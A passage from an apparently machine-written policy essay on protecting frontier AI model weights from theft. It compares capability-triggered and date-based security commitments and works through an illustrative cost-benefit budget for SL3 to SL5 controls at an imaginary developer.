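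Nobody can predict when a dangerous model will arrive, but that doesn't mean a developer should wait for better forecasts. Suppose the model could arrive at any time from January 2027 to January 2032, a much wider range with the same midpoint of July 2029. The best opening date then moves from July 2028 to November 2027, because an early arrival has become more likely and opening late is a worse mistake than opening early. Uncertainty is a stronger argument against SL5 if it includes a large chance that no model will ever need it, and that possibility is a reason to buy the cheap preparation first.

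The objection that an unused option may excuse delay is harder to answer. A developer could point to its designs and reserved site as proof that it takes state attackers seriously, and keep running a dangerous model at SL3. Under the Task Force's draft, each organisation decides which of its models need SL5, and the harm to research and sales will still be a reason not to switch to it. The company could also be wrong about how long the switch would take. It could test its estimate with regular drills, moving one real team and one model into secure conditions and timing the work, but drills wouldn't make it go through with the upgrade.

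### Whether capability triggers leave enough time

Most leading developers have published policies that tie security upgrades to what their models can do. A typical policy lists some dangerous abilities, has the company test its new models for them, and calls for stronger protection once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Under these policies, developers don't have to forecast when they will need an upgrade, and a developer whose models never become dangerous never has to pay for SL5.

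A trigger works only if the time between reaching the threshold and needing the protection is longer than the lead time. A few weeks' notice is enough to change login rules, but a building that takes 30 months to construct needs a very low threshold. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the security tasks that models can complete grows about 80-fold in 30 months. If SL5 became necessary once a model could do a month's expert work, or about 160 hours, construction would have to begin when models could complete only two-hour tasks, and few boards would approve a billion-dollar building on that evidence.

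The 2025 versions of these policies mostly avoided the problem by requiring little security. Google DeepMind's policy called for only SL2 even for very dangerous models, and a developer could probably reach that level in time. Nevo also criticised the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for not committing the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's May 2025 revision loosened its standard for protecting against insiders.

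Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap. An unofficial summary, *responsible scaling policy v3*, explains that the higher security requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. The roadmap therefore replaces firm commitments with goals that have target dates, and Anthropic reports its progress on them.

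GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the new version leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

Dated goals have an advantage over triggers for controls that take a long time to build, because work can begin before any model is dangerous and outsiders can see whether it is on schedule. A promise to have SL5 as soon as a model needs it isn't credible from a company that hasn't started building. But Mowshowitz is right that a dated goal doesn't stop a company from releasing a model before the protection is ready, and a company can change its dates.

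Anthropic's own dates suggest the gap could be large. Its target for the company-wide improvements, July 2027, is later than the earliest date it thought its models might automate research. It didn't include those improvements among the goals it expected to have mostly finished by that earlier date. It was also sceptical that isolated networks, which the Task Force's design depends on, would be feasible within the next one to two years.

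A developer can create more time by pausing. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model while it developed new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Johnson describes a delay to the model's release, while *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (SecurityWeek, 2026) describes a delay to its training. The new protections concern unauthorised hacking, and neither account indicates that they would make the weights harder to steal.

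The six-week delay is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost to get protections ready. A developer could shorten access lists or fix an interface in six weeks, but going from nothing to SL5 would take about 20 times as long because it requires a building that takes 30 months.

Triggers work better if the developer has already prepared for the upgrade. It could start the slow controls on set calendar dates and use a capability threshold only to decide when to activate SL5. If it releases a new model every six months and needs six months to activate SL5, the threshold has to be low enough that a model crosses it one release before the model that needs SL5. Without the preparation, a model would have to cross it five releases before.

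## A worked budget for an imaginary developer

A developer can turn attacker tiers into a budget by estimating the yearly chance of theft by each kind of attacker, pricing a few packages of controls, and comparing what each package costs with what it saves. The example below does this for an imaginary company, and all of its numbers are illustrative.

### Risks and losses at the start

The company is just short of SL3, roughly where the reviews that Faisal describes placed OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates the yearly chance of theft by criminals and insiders at 6%, by standard state operations (OC4) at 12%, and by top-priority state operations (OC5) at 10%. These add up to 28%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.94 × 0.88 × 0.90), or about 26%, but the sum is simpler to use and differs little.

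A real company would struggle to defend these percentages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, but that kind of break-in is poor evidence of how often attackers steal weights.

A theft would cost the company $10 billion and other people $50 billion. The $10 billion is far more than retraining the model would cost, since the same report puts the development cost of closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the loss comes from rivals catching up. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could endanger a developer's whole business and erase years of a country's technological lead. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, destructive malware that spread through many organisations' computers, cost more than $10 billion in total, so the assumed $50 billion in outside damage equals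 about five such attacks.

Each percentage point of yearly theft risk costs the company $100 million. It costs everyone together, including the company, $600 million.

### Three packages of controls

Package A completes SL3 for $100 million a year. Package B reaches SL4 for a further $400 million a year, and Package C reaches SL5 for another $1.5 billion. These costs include lost research time as well as equipment and wages. The next table shows the yearly chance of theft that remains after each package.

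| Security | Criminals and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| With A (SL3) | 2% | 9% | 10% | 21% |
| With A and B (SL4) | 2% | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| With A, B and C (SL5) | 2% | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Multiplying each fall in risk by the value of a percentage point gives the yearly savings.

| Package | Extra cost | Saving for the developer | Saving for everyone | Net gain for the developer | Net gain for everyone |
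|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $700 million | $4.2 billion | $600 million | $4.1 billion |
| B | $400 million | $600 million | $3.6 billion | $200 million | $3.2 billion |
| C | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $3.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

Package A saves the company seven times its cost. Part of that saving comes from preventing attacks by states, which use many of the same routes as criminals. Package B saves slightly more than it costs. Package C loses the company $1 billion a year, although it would leave everyone, including the company, $1.5 billion better off in total.

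A company that considers only its own losses should therefore buy A and B for $500 million a year and accept a 15% chance of theft. It would buy C as well only if somebody else changed its incentives. C would save other people $2.5 billion a year, so if a government paid the company between $1 billion and $2.5 billion a year to adopt it, both the company and the public would gain.

The Gordon–Loeb ceiling is a rough check on these totals. The company's expected loss at the start is $2.8 billion a year, so the ceiling is 37% of that, or about $1 billion. A and B together cost 18% of the expected loss, and all three packages cost 71%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the ceiling to controls on AI agents, describes spending more than a third of the expected harm as over-insuring. By that standard, C over-insures the company. But the expected loss for everyone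 is $16.8 billion, and all three packages cost only 12% of that. The ceiling can also fail for large one-off purchases like C, so exceeding it is only a reason to recheck the figures.

As a share of Anthropic's yearly operating costs, A and B would be about 1.5% and all three packages about 6%.

### Paying to have SL5 ready

The company can't buy C at short notice. Suppose C would take three years of preparation at $200 million a year, or $600 million in total.

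Each year of using C is worth a net $1.5 billion to society. If the company would need C for only one year, preparing is worthwhile for society when the chance of needing it is at least 40%, because 40% of $1.5 billion is $600 million, the cost of preparing. If the company would need it for two years, the threshold falls to 20%. These calculations ignore interest and assume that without preparation the company could not use C at any point in the period.

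Preparing never pays for the company itself, however likely the need, because the company loses another $1 billion every year it uses C. A public subsidy that covered only the preparation wouldn't change that.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that security features are cheaper to include when a data centre is being built. If the company is building new sites anyway and including the features then halves the cost of preparation, the thresholds fall to 20% for one year of use and 10% for two.

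### Budgeting by level or by return

A company can budget for these packages in two ways. Under level-driven budgeting, it decides which security level its model requires and buys everything on that level's list. Under return-driven budgeting, it keeps buying as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

Under level-driven budgeting, the company buys A and B if it decides that its model requires SL4, just as it would under return-driven budgeting based on its own losses. If it decides on SL5, it buys all three, as it would under return-driven budgeting that counted everyone's losses. The methods differ more in how they go wrong than in what the company ends up buying.

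Level-driven budgeting can waste money on some of the controls in a package. Suppose $150 million of B's controls provide five of its six percentage points of protection, and the other $250 million provide one. A return-driven company would buy only the cheaper part and gain $350 million a year instead of $200 million. But the experts RAND consulted disagreed about which SL4 controls matter most, so the company might leave out the wrong ones.

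Return-driven budgeting relies on guesses that managers can change. B is no longer worth its cost if someone lowers its estimated effect from six percentage points to less than four. A manager who dislikes B's restrictions has a reason to prefer the lower figure, and nobody could prove it wrong. It is much easier for an auditor to check whether the company has installed the controls on a list than to check such an estimate.

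RAND doesn't prescribe a security level, so somebody still has to choose one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mixes the two methods. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, and since April the level for misuse has been "2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this means RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, so it covers much the same attackers as Package A. But Google can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security other developers give similar models. Under that exception, the imaginary company could skip Package B if all its rivals were at SL3.

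Google's argument for flexibility is that some protections do much less for society if other developers don't match them. The example partly supports this. If half of the thefts that C prevents happened instead at a rival with a similar model, C would save society $1.5 billion a year rather than $3 billion and would only break even, but B would still be well worth having.

Anthropic's earlier policy was more strictly level-driven. GovAI explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Suppose the imaginary company has made the same promise, needs SL5 for one year, and would earn $3 billion from its new model in that year. It would earn nothing from the model if it hadn't prepared, and $3 billion minus C's net cost of $1 billion if it had. Preparing then pays for the company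 itself if the chance of needing SL5 is above 30%. But this holds only if the company keeps its promise, and Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

A company could also set a budget as a share of its resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for vaguely estimating the resources it should devote to containment instead of setting a measurable threshold for the protection itself. The criticism is fair, since the imaginary company could spend $500 million a year on the wrong controls and still face a 28% chance of theft. But nobody can directly measure whether the chance is 15% or 28%. A more practical threshold might be that a team of testers with $10 million, the largest OC4 budget, fails to get the weights out.

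Regulators can make the two methods agree by changing what a company gains from reaching a level. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry bodies created these regimes because they thought market forces alone wouldn't produce enough security, and they used rewards and penalties to change companies' incentives.

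Mitch and colleagues describe three such regimes for AI. Their effects on the imaginary company would differ:

- **Government-enforced standards** could make C worthwhile with an expected penalty of more than $1 billion a year. If inspectors caught violations only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion.
- **Authorisation for federal use** would work only if the company stood to lose more than $1 billion a year in profit from government business.
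- **Industry certification** would probably stop well short of C, because every member would lose money by adopting it. Mitch and colleagues expect these schemes to set weaker requirements so that companies will join.

They expect government-enforced standards to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. In this example, a regulator would need to enforce standards only for C, because A and B already pay for themselves.

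### Which decisions survive a change of assumptions

Since the inputs are guesses, the company should check whether its decisions depend on them. The next table repeats the calculation with three less favourable sets of assumptions and shows each package's net gain in millions of dollars a year.

| Assumptions | A for the developer | B for the developer | B for everyone | C for the developer | C for everyone |
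|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +600 | +200 | +3,200 | −1,000 | +1,500 |
| Half the effect | +250 | −100 | +1,400 | −1,250 | 0 |
| Double the productivity cost | +570 | −50 | +2,950 | −2,000 | +500 |
| New cheap route, left open | +300 | −300 | +200 | −1,500 | −1,500 |

If every control works half as well as the company hoped, A is still easily worth its cost, but B loses the company $100 million a year. C only breaks even for society as a whole, so preparing for it is never worth the money.

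Halving the damage from a theft would have the same effect on these figures. A pays for the company if a theft would cost it at least $1.4 billion, and B does if the loss would be at least about $6.7 billion. C is worthwhile for everyone if the total damage would be at least $30 billion. A company that counted only a $500 million development cost as its loss would therefore wrongly reject all three packages.

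B would still be worth its cost if the most pessimistic of RAND's experts were right about top-priority state operations, because it would save the company $500 million a year by stopping standard state operations.

**Double the productivity cost.** Suppose lost research time and delays make up $30 million of A's cost, $250 million of B's and $1 billion of C's. Doubling these amounts hardly affects A, but it turns B's $200 million gain for the company into a $50 million loss. C is still worthwhile for everyone, though by much less. Preparing for C no longer pays if the company would use it for only one year, and with two years of use it pays only if the chance of needing C is at least 60%.

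An overrun of this size is quite possible. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening two 100-megawatt data centres a year late would cost about as much as C's yearly productivity cost.

**A new cheap attack route.** Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software the company uses throughout its data centres, and attackers can exploit it at little cost. While the flaw remains, the yearly chance of theft can't fall below 5% by criminals and insiders, 9% by standard state operations and 9% by top-priority ones. Package A is still worth its price, but B lowers the risk by only one percentage point, and C doesn't lower it at all. A company that bought all three packages would spend $2 billion a year and still face a 23% chance of theft. These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic, since an output limit might still stop the thief.

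Suppose the company can close the route for $50 million a year. If it already has A and B, doing so cuts the risk from 23% to 15% and saves $800 million a year, a far better return than any of the packages. A company that owns A alone should also close the route before buying B.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies how long it takes to remove such flaws through repeated testing and repair when the set of possible attacks is fixed. If there are N possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding each one that remains, and repairs always work and last, the chance of having missed any is at most δ after ln(N/δ)/ε rounds. With 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one in a week's testing, the company needs up to 153 weeks, or almost three years, to be 95% sure that it has fixed them all. If new attacks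 keep becoming possible, testing can eventually deal with each one without ever reaching a point where none remain.

Majumdar and Chavan also model the attacker's response. The defender first pays to find flaws in advance and to repair them after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for them. Faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. A shorter break-in is less useful to a company protecting weights, because a repair can't retrieve a copy the attacker has already taken.

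An attacker's response could change the decision about B in either direction. If B persuaded states to give up standard operations against the company altogether, it would cut the risk by ten percentage points instead of six and save $1 billion a year. But a state might make the company a top priority. If two of the five percentage points of risk that B removes from standard operations came back as risk from top-priority operations, B would save only $400 million a year, which is the same as its cost.

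On these numbers the company should buy A immediately, since A would still gain the company $220 million a year even if its controls were half as effective and its productivity cost doubled. B is a closer decision for the company, though it remains worthwhile for everyone in every row of the table. The company should also keep some engineers free to deal with new routes. If the company had A and B, a $50 million-a-year team that could quickly close a route like the one above would pay for itself if such a route had more than about a 6% chance of appearing in a given year.
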